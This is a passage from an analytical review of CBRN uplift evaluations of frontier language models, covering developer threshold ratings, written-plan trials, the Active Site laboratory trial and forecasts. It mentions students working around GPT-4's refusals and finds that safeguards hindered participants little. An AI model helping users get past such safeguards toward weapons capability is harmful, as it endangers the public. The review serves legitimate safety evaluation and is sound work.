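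- *Threat relevance*: what danger the test relates to, what result would rule it in or out, and a sample question.
- *Construction and grading*: how many questions there are, in what format, and who or what marks them.
- *Elicitation*: which model version the testers used, which safeguards were active, and how they prompted it.
- *Performance*: averages, uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
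- *Baseline*: how people did on the same test, or why no human comparison was possible.
- *Interpretation*: the conclusion, what would have shown it to be wrong, and any disagreement about it.

If publishing a detail would be dangerous, a developer can give it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM grades only the report, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a useless test.

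Reed and colleagues examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports dated from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed at the time. No report met seven of the criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of the prompting, or a statement of what result would have overturned its conclusion.

The missing details can change how a score looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model was above the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. They acknowledge that the VCT comparison is flawed because the experts took a stricter version of the test than Gemini did.

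The same problem affects the ProtocolQA scores for Nova. Its 49% may not be comparable to a strong expert's 54%, because OpenAI had turned the multiple-choice questions into open ones, which are harder, and Krishna and colleagues don't specify which format they used. The comparison may therefore overstate how well Nova did relative to the expert.

### From scores to ratings

A developer's safety policy typically names a dangerous capability and sets a threshold at which the model would need stronger protection. No written test measures that capability directly, so the developer has to judge from the scores whether the model has reached the threshold.

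Amazon's threshold, like the one quoted at the start, is uplift beyond what public tools or research provide that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Krishna and colleagues combined the written tests with an outside study of nearly 800 participants and concluded that Nova was below the threshold. But the study found a "meaningful performance uplift" in planning radiological attacks, so Amazon added more filters and monitoring.

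These findings can be consistent, because reliably producing and deploying a weapon takes much more than a better plan. But the one-paragraph account of the study omits the size of the uplift, so readers can't tell how close Nova came to the threshold. The added filters don't help answer that, because they leave the model's ability unchanged.

OpenAI took a different approach with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, rating it "High" for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, without claiming proof that it could help a novice cause severe harm. By acting when it could not rule out the danger, OpenAI accepted that it would burden some harmless models, rather than wait for proof and release some dangerous ones with too little protection.

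Anthropic's 2026 system cards treat the company's CB-1 threshold, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, as reached, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. CB-1 is more relevant to the non-expert in this scenario, because a known weapon would be dangerous enough.

Reflection gave Beam its "Limited" rating for both biological and chemical weapons, which it defines as no material change in the balance between attack and defence, and no material growth in the threat, relative to comparable open-weight models. The rating therefore describes added risk rather than Beam's absolute capability. Beam tied for third of 13 models on the VCT questions without images. It came first on the human-pathogen test with 61%, against an expert reference of 31%, but all 13 models beat that reference and only one percentage point separated the top five.

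Reflection cautions that a higher WMDP chemistry score does not by itself demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability. A low score doesn't rule out that capability either, because a test of separate facts can't show whether a model could guide someone through a whole process. The test therefore gives only weak support to Reflection's conclusion that Beam's chemical knowledge remains at the level of general, public science.

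| Model | Verdict | What the verdict claims |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High, as a precaution | OpenAI could not rule out serious help to novices |
| Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 not | Known weapons call for the stronger protection, novel ones not yet |
| Nova 2.0 Lite (Amazon) | Below the threshold | No material uplift beyond public tools or research of the kind the threshold describes |
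| Beam (Reflection) | Limited | No material addition to what comparable open models offer |

### No worse than what?

Finding that a model gives no more help than an existing open model is different from finding that it gives no more help than internet search. The choice of baseline matters here, just as it changed the uplift figure in the cabinet example. Beam could be rated "Limited" and still be far more useful than a search engine, if existing open models are too.

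Reflection has a good argument for its choice of baseline. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so withholding Beam would not take the existing models away from anyone. The difference one more model makes is therefore the right quantity for deciding whether to release it.

Comparing each new open model with the best one before it can miss a large change over many releases, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each model gives 5% more help than the last, and every developer judges 5% to be immaterial. After ten releases, the newest model gives about 63% more help than the original baseline ($1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$), but no developer has reported a material increase. A fixed reference point, such as what people could do with a search engine alone, would show the accumulated change.

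Amazon's wording can be read either way. An open-weight model that anyone can download is arguably a "public tool". If it counts as one, Amazon's threshold rises every time another company releases a stronger open model, and Nova could stay below it while becoming more capable.

Reflection also ran a small trial with people, but its choice of baseline limits what the trial can show. Twenty participants without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a strong open model from another company. An expert graded the plans. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

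Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, which the trial can't support. If one novice in ten could write a good plan with Beam's help, a group of ten would contain no such person about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). The trial also had no group with only a search engine, so it couldn't measure either model's uplift over search.

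## Trials in which non-experts wrote plans

Other trials have included a comparison group with only the internet, which Reflection's trial lacked. Participants answer technical questions or write a plan for an attack, and researchers compare those who had a language model with those who did not. The results indicate whether a person working with a model can produce correct written answers and plans.

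### How researchers set up a fair comparison

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners plan a cabinet. They split the beginners at random into two equal groups, because if people could choose, the keener ones might pick the chatbot more often, and their plans would be better even without it. One group gets the chatbot and the internet, the other gets only the internet, and both have the same number of hours. A cabinetmaker then grades the plans without knowing who had the chatbot, because a grader who expects it to help may see quality that isn't there.

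The difference between the two groups' average grades is an estimate of uplift, but each grade is a grader's opinion of a plan that nobody has carried out. If the plans were for furniture, the researchers could build a few pieces to find out how good the grader's judgement is. They can't do that with weapons, so any figure in these trials for a plan's chance of success is an untested estimate.

### Two trials with early models

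Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, report RAND's trial of two models from summer 2023. It had 45 researchers in 15 teams of three, called cells, and each cell had seven weeks to plan a biological attack on paper. The main comparison used 12 cells. Four had only the internet, and eight also had one of the models. Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9, and the study combined the two kinds of score in a geometric mean,

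$$V = \sqrt{B \times O}$$

where $B$ is biological and $O$ operational feasibility. A plan that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, so a strong half cannot make up for a hopeless one.

The plans made with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. The difference was far from statistically significant ($p = 0.64$), but the trial could have detected only a difference of about one point or more. No plan scored as satisfactory.

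The trial also provides little evidence about non-experts, because the main cells were meant to include someone with experience in biology and someone used to language models. Two extra cells with little experience of either had models and produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. No similar cell worked without a model, so the trial can't show whether the models helped them. A cell of people highly experienced with language models wrote the best plan, and Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of published research.

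OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, in which 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people with at least one university course in biology did five written tasks. Members of each group were randomly assigned to work with or without GPT-4, and the graders did not know who had used it. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and by 0.25 for the other group.

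None of these gains was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Without a correction, 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce one false alarm on average, even if the model had no effect. OpenAI used the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of 20 would have to reach 0.25%. OpenAI notes that total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only thing tested. It also notes that such corrections guard against false alarms, but that missing a real effect may be worse in a test for danger.

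The biologists gained more than the students, but the trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of safeguards. The biologists had a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody should treat the two trials as conclusive. That was right at the time, and the trials are now of historical interest because the models they used are so old.

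### Novices with the models of 2025

In February 2026, a team mostly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI published a trial with much stronger models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of tasks, all done on a computer ("in silico"). The tasks were questions and coding problems with scored answers, and participants did not have to plan an attack.

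Ten of the novices, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked on the written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had a technical background and could program. Each usually did one long coding task under one of the two conditions. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours. Those with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for the later participants, Claude Opus 4, and check one model's answers against another's.

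Models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, though, which compares the odds of a right answer to a wrong one and comes out higher than the ratio of the accuracies themselves. With the rounded figures,

$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.05/0.95} \approx 3.9 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \frac{0.17}{0.05} = 3.4$$

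so $U$, as defined at the start, is nearer 3.4. That is still a large effect. Even so, more than four in five answers were wrong with a model's help.

| Task set | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The novices with models did better than the internet group on seven of the eight sets. The exception was the long virology task, for which everyone received the key research paper. The internet group didn't have to find that paper, which suggests that models help partly by finding the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is weak evidence.

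Experts working without models had taken four of the question sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. Time alone doesn't explain the novices' result, because novices with only the internet had the same limit and scored 5.1%. But the experts might have scored higher if they had also had 90 minutes.

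On most question sets, the best model working alone outscored the novices who had models. On one molecular biology test, the model scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so the novices probably lost some points by overruling correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found a clear gain from combining people and models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where the novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The gain might have come from asking follow-up questions, but it might also reflect a leak, because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data on that test early.

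Even when novices said they were completely certain, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without about 35%. Models improved the novices' judgement of their own answers, but a person who is certain and wrong has no reason to check an answer before acting on it.

Safeguards seem to have hindered participants very little. Of those with models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic conditions, but the figure doesn't support so strong a claim. The figure comes mainly from an automated analysis of what people wrote about their work, and someone who doesn't mention a refusal may still have received one. The virology questions also leave out openly hazardous material, so a model that answered them might still refuse an explicit request for a weapon.

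On six of the trial's eight task sets, all the answers came from just ten people, and most written questions had only two respondents each. Some participants had also evaluated language models before, so although they were new to biology, they had experience getting answers from a chatbot.

### A trial across four kinds of weapon

The largest of these trials comes from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. Gupta and colleagues describe it in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026). They tested an unnamed Amazon model before its release, and their 527 participants wrote complete plans in one of the four CBRN domains. This may not be the study behind Amazon's report on Nova 2.0 Lite, because that study had nearly 800 participants.

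Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum for participants' training. For the chemical, biological and radiological domains, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The nuclear domain had no minimum, and its maximum was two courses in nuclear science. They reasoned that people with no scientific training could not act on a model's guidance, and that experts can already plan such things, so experts' results wouldn't show whether a model creates a new threat.

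The second argument may well be right, but the trial's design assumes it, so the trial can't test it. In three of the four domains, the "non-expert" is therefore someone who has studied some of the science, so the findings don't extend to the person in the scenario who has studied none.

Of more than 7,000 people invited, over 2,000 registered, and the researchers sorted those who qualified into three groups:

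- *The search group* planned for six hours with a search engine and then went home.
- *The model group* planned for six hours with the model and then went home.
- *The switching group* planned for six hours with a search engine, then came back for a second day and spent four hours revising the same plan with the model.

At least two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. The technical experts judged the science at each stage. The operational experts, who had backgrounds in areas such as terrorism research and policing, judged whether the person could carry out the non-scientific parts without getting caught. If two scores differed too much, another expert joined the scoring.

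These groups allow two measurements. Help in writing a plan, which the paper calls generative uplift, is the model group's average minus the average of everyone who spent the first day with a search engine. Help in revising a plan, or revisionist uplift, is the switching group's second-day average minus its own first-day average:

$$U_{\text{write}} = \bar{x}_{\text{model}} - \bar{x}_{\text{search, day 1}} \qquad\qquad U_{\text{revise}} = \bar{x}_{\text{switch, day 2}} - \bar{x}_{\text{switch, day 1}}$$

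Uplift counts as "material" only if the gain on a single measure, such as the accuracy of one stage, is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and is at least a tenth of the scale. That is one point on an 11-point scale, or ten percentage points on an estimated chance of success. Both conditions have to hold for writing and for revising.

The paper also has criteria that don't compare groups. One is whether experts rated at least 10% of a sample of the model's instruction as equal to that of an expert teacher. Another is whether the experts' average estimate of a plan's chance of reaching delivery exceeded the rate at which past plots reached that stage. Each estimate in the table is the lower of two averages, one from the technical experts and one from the operational experts.

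| Domain | Plans made with the model | Rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Historical threshold | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

Only the radiological domain showed material uplift. The paper describes it as slightly above the threshold, and the text mentions significant gains only in the technical scores for writing plans. Under the paper's own rule, a gain in revising plans must also have passed, but the text doesn't discuss it. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of existing plans but not the science.

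Amazon then added training data aimed at the radiological weakness and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the model fell below the thresholds in a retest under the same framework, but they give no scores or group sizes for the retest. Because part of the remedy was a filter, the result doesn't show that the model itself contains less radiological knowledge.

The historical thresholds, which come from a count of past plots, should be treated with some caution. The radiological threshold is only about 7% because just three of 42 known plots got as far as using a weapon. One more would have raised it to nearly 10%. The chemical plans had an estimated 11% chance of success, which was below the chemical threshold of 55% but would have passed the radiological one. Whether plans count as reliable therefore depends on how often past plotters in that domain succeeded as well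 as on how good the plans are.

The criterion for "instruction" is weaker still, and the model met it in at least 96% of cases in every domain. A conversation counted if one of the model's replies contained a word from a list that included "steps" and "procedure" and a word from another that included "gram" and "liter", so an ordinary cooking recipe would qualify.

### What the second day mixes together

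The switching group had the model on its second day, but it also had four more hours, a night's rest and a chance to reread its own work. Because no group came back to revise with only a search engine, the second-day gain can't be attributed to the model alone.

Suppose that plans average 40 out of 100 on the first day and 52 after revision with the model. If people revising with a search engine would have reached 48, the model added only 4 points, which is immaterial under the paper's rule. If they would have stayed at 40, the model added all 12, which is material. The measured gain would be 12 points in both cases. Inviting the search group back for a second day would have shown how much the model added, because those people had already done the same first day.

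Extra time usually improves a plan, so the missing comparison probably makes help in revising look larger than it was. That casts doubt on the chemical result, where the gain appeared only in revising. It matters less for the biological plans, which showed no material uplift even with the second day's advantages. The radiological result is also somewhat less affected, because the rule also requires a gain in writing, and the groups had equal time to write.

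Because the rule requires a model to help with both writing and revising plans, a model that was very good at repairing a plan but useless for starting one could never count as giving material uplift, even though someone with a half-finished plan may be the most likely person to ask for help. The problem is more than theoretical, since Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions for writing and revising in at least one domain. Their rule makes a false alarm unlikely but a missed effect more likely, the trade-off that worried OpenAI in 2024.

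The comparison of writing also has weaknesses. The paper calls the trial randomised, but it describes only an effort to balance the groups by experience with language models, not random assignment. If the students in the model group happened to be more able, their ability would be counted as uplift. The text also gives 527 participants, while the listed groups add up to 531. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but four people can hardly have changed the results.

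Blinding may also have been imperfect. Staff removed phrases that revealed the use of a model, but they could not remove the model's style. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, answers written with models were longer and contained many more step-by-step lists, and a grader could learn to recognise these features.

### Why expert-level advice may not raise the scores

Experts rated nearly the same share of the model's chemical and radiological instruction as expert-level (69% in one domain and 68% in the other), but only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

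The expert rating measures only how good the model's help was, but uplift also depends on the baseline. If a cabinetmaker rates a chatbot's advice as expert, but a free website has advice just as good, beginners using the website will write equally good plans. The trial used the expert rating only for work done with the model. If search alone had reached expert level in, hypothetically, 62% of the chemical cases, the model's advantage would have been seven points. OpenAI's researchers concluded from their 2024 trial that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than they had realised, which gives some reason to expect a strong baseline.

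Good advice also helps only if participants work it into the plan. They held 6,829 conversations with Amazon's model, about 19 for each plan written with it, and then had to decide what to keep and how to fit it together. The novices who did worse than the models they were using show how much good advice can be lost in this process. One excellent answer also can't make up for weaknesses at several other stages, for the same reason that perfect help with one stage made little difference in the earlier arithmetic.

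Other features of the trial may have hidden real help from the model. The paper describes the search engine as something people had instead of the model, which suggests that the model group had to do without it. A real user would have both, as the participants in the 2024 trials did. The instructions also told graders not to mark a plan down for short bullet points if they felt fairly sure that the writer could have filled in the rest. This prevents plans from scoring higher just because a model made them wordy, which was a concern in OpenAI's trial. But an expert may fill a gap without noticing that the writer couldn't have, and would then overrate the plans of people who had no model to ask.

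### Two answers about biology

Zhang and colleagues found that models more than tripled novices' accuracy in biology, while Gupta and colleagues found biology the least worrying of their four domains. Differences in how the trials express uplift don't explain the conflict, because the models added 31 percentage points on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which would easily have met Amazon's requirement of a tenth of the scale.

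The tasks differed much more. A novice can get a test question right by copying what the model says, and about 80% of those with models reported getting direct answers to key questions. Someone writing a plan has no fixed answer to copy and has to notice which questions need asking. Amazon's biology participants had all taken a course in the subject, so their search group probably started from a higher level than people with degrees in English and film. The models also differed, and Amazon's may have been weaker at biology.

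Amazon's trial is closer to the scenario because it scored whole plans, and a set of correct answers may not add up to a complete recipe. But its scores are harder to verify than those on test questions, which have an answer key. When experts give a biological plan a 7% chance of reaching delivery, nobody can check whether the true figure is 2% or 20%. The lack of uplift on whole biological plans is therefore more relevant than the uplift on single questions, but less well established.

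## Trials in which novices did the laboratory work

Laboratory trials give the most direct evidence on whether novices can carry out the work. Participants do the work themselves and instruments measure what they produce, so the result doesn't depend on an expert's opinion of a plan. These trials are slow and expensive, and the public results come mostly from one large trial and one very small one.

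### The Active Site trial

The large trial ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that measures what AI can do in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, so the "non-experts" here were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology.

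The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five harmless tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks, which together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, were cell culture (keeping cells alive and multiplying), assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The fifth task was measuring genetic material. The researchers chose unrelated materials for the different tasks so that the results could not be combined into anything dangerous.

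For each task, participants received a goal and had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous conversations, were off during the trial.

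Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in. A firewall blocked the internet group from using models, including the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could ask other people for help online. Two couriers collected the finished samples and shuffled them, so the staff who tested them couldn't tell who had made each one. This blinded the testers better than was possible in the trials of written plans, where writing style could reveal who wrote a plan.

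### Nine people finished

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

A ratio below 1 means the internet group succeeded more often, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

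The interval is this wide because only nine people succeeded. If one more person with models and one fewer without them had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.23, which would have seemed to favour the models.

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. From pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, and that about 75 people per group would therefore give them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

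The main result therefore can't establish whether the models helped. It does rule out the large absolute gain the team had planned for. At a success rate of 40.4%, about 31 people with models would have finished, but only four did. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. That conclusion is well supported if it means that most novices still failed. It is much less well supported if it refers to the ratio, because the interval includes the doubling the team was looking for.

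The nine successes are also relevant to the earlier arithmetic about chains of stages. People could attempt the virus task only after succeeding at cell culture, so finishing the core tasks meant succeeding at both DNA assembly and virus production. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about four people across the two groups should have managed both. Nine did, which suggests that some participants were more skilled or persistent at everything.

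### Signs of help on single tasks

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, but it narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.059$). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without ($p = 0.025$). This comparison is less reliable than its lower $p$-value suggests, because it excludes people after random assignment. If discouraged participants were more likely to quit one group than the other, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

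The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, arguing that each is a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks after the warm-up would have required $p$ below 0.0125, and neither figure is that low. Still, the model group also finished cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so the model probably did help with that task, if modestly.

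How much weight each result deserves depends partly on whether the team had planned to look for it:

| Analysis | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Planned, main outcome | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
| Each task by itself | Planned | No significant difference among all participants |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | Planned, as support | 79.7% with models, 62.5% without |
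| Partial success on each task | Planned | Higher with models, except in virus production |
| Time to success | Planned, exploratory | Cell culture about six days sooner with models |
| Progress through single steps | Exploratory | Model group ahead at 21 of 22 steps |
| Combined estimate for a typical task | Post hoc | 1.42 times the success rate (0.74 to 2.62) |

"Planned" includes some decisions the team made after the trial began. The team registered its full statistical plan while the work was under way. After the last session, it lowered the threshold for success in virus production because the supplies it had provided made the original threshold unrealistic. It did both before learning who had been in which group, so it could not have tailored these decisions to favour either group.

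The planned analysis showed little because there were so few successes, so Hong and colleagues produced a combined estimate by fitting one statistical model to all five tasks. The model used the results of each task to inform the estimates for the others and allowed for differences in skill between people. The estimated gain on a typical task was 1.42 times, with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. The upper limit of 2.62 matches that of the main result by coincidence. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The combined model uses the data more efficiently than the main analysis does, but because the team turned to it in response to the planned analysis's results, its estimates are best read as a prediction to test in the next trial.

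The group with AI models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps (16 of 17 in Active Site's own summary), but the steps are not separate tests. If more people in one group start a task, that group will usually still be ahead at the next step and the one after, so a single early advantage could account for most of the 21. The team estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

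An early lead may matter to someone who has more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, but the trial ended too soon to test it. In DNA assembly, the model group was ahead at every step except the last, where it was slightly behind.

### Where the models helped and where they misled

Participants had little trouble getting usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. But DNA assembly required the models to analyse sequences and recommend particular fragments and materials, and they often got these wrong. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups were right about equally often.

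These were factual errors, which a better model could avoid. Hong and colleagues mention that newer systems built for biology make fewer mistakes with sequences, so the DNA result is the most likely to be out of date. A newer model would not necessarily help a participant who lacked manual skill.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. The models could have helped a little more with this because they could examine photographs, but 40% of the people who had them never uploaded one. Those who used the models more, or sent more pictures, did no better at cell culture. Heavier use may still have helped, because people who are struggling probably ask more questions.

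Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to the models came to think that the models had helped them less, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

Both sides of the tacit-knowledge dispute have to account for the cell-culture result. The researchers had expected the task to be hard without a mentor because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half the internet group managed it. Written instructions and videos evidently helped more than expected. On the other tasks after the warm-up, more than four in five people in each group failed, though the results can't show whether the cause was missing skill, bad information or lack of time.

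Some conditions of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire anything. They did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and the virus was simpler to make than influenza. Other conditions made the work harder. Participants had only 156 hours, couldn't ask anyone for advice, and were paid volunteers with no strong reason to persist. Luca Righetti, a co-author who wrote about the trial for METR, says it isn't yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

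### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller study suggests the same, though it could hardly have been conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Each participant could attempt the procedure twice.

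| Result | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first row looks like a threefold gain. But suppose that the model made no difference and that the same four people would have finished at the first attempt in either group. Random assignment would still put at least three of them in the model group

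$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}\binom{5}{1}+\binom{5}{4}\binom{5}{0}}{\binom{10}{4}} = \frac{55}{210} \approx 26\%$$

of the time. By the last row the difference is one person. Experts also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which probably helped both groups and makes the success rates a poor guide to what a person could do alone.

The pilot's observations are more useful than its scores. In early runs, the team used a version of ChatGPT that could watch and talk, because it expected beginners to prefer being shown what to do. They mostly found it distracting and went back to text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The text-based o1 seemed to fix that problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, notes that a confidently stated error at the bench can waste hours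 and lead a beginner to improvise unsafely.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal significance tests make little sense for studies like theirs, and that researchers should instead record in detail how people use a model and where they go wrong. They are right that such records show more about how a model helps. But it took a comparison group and a count to show that most experts' expectations for the Active Site trial were far too high.

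### British results, and the wait for newer models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that non-experts who used models to write a procedure for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with a group using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). This figure measures the participants' writing, not their laboratory work. The Institute had some model-written procedures tried in a laboratory to check its scoring, which is evidence that the text can be correct, but not that non-experts could follow it.

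Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* blurred this by reporting that people were "almost five times more likely" to succeed and that the Institute had tested the ability in a laboratory. The figure of 4.7 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible procedure, for example, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54% of the model group had, which is 2.7 times the share.

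Transformer also quotes an internal finding by the Institute that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to a model. This finding alone doesn't measure uplift, because more than half of Active Site's internet group succeeded at cell culture without a model. The Institute says it hopes to release more of its results on how using models affects success in the lab.

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared by late 2026, partly because such trials take so long. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Its results describe systems that are now more than a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still calls the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks mixed.

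### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median answers. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Would finish with internet only | Would finish with models |
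|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Most forecasters expected far too many successes, and the virologists overestimated the most. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

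The experts mainly mispredicted how many novices would succeed. The full group's median forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is within the trial's confidence interval. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of only 1.33, almost exactly the post-hoc estimate for the core tasks. The virologists were the worst at predicting how many novices would finish, but they may have been about right on how much the models would help, though the trial is too small to tell.

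Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems appropriate because the trial measured only one part of the long series of steps that could lead to such an outbreak, and measured it imprecisely.

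For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, the median forecast was that 7% of the model group would finish, and for a repeat in 2030 it was 11%. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. The forecasters had just been badly wrong, and their close agreement may only mean that they had all moved to the number they had been shown.

Experts have also erred in the other direction, by underestimating how soon models would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities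 Test. Most participants thought a model would first do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

People in this field thus underestimated how soon models would pass written tests and overestimated how much they would help in the laboratory. The o3 model, which had met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk fivefold, was also among those available in the Active Site trial. Only 5.2% of the novices who could use these models finished the core tasks.

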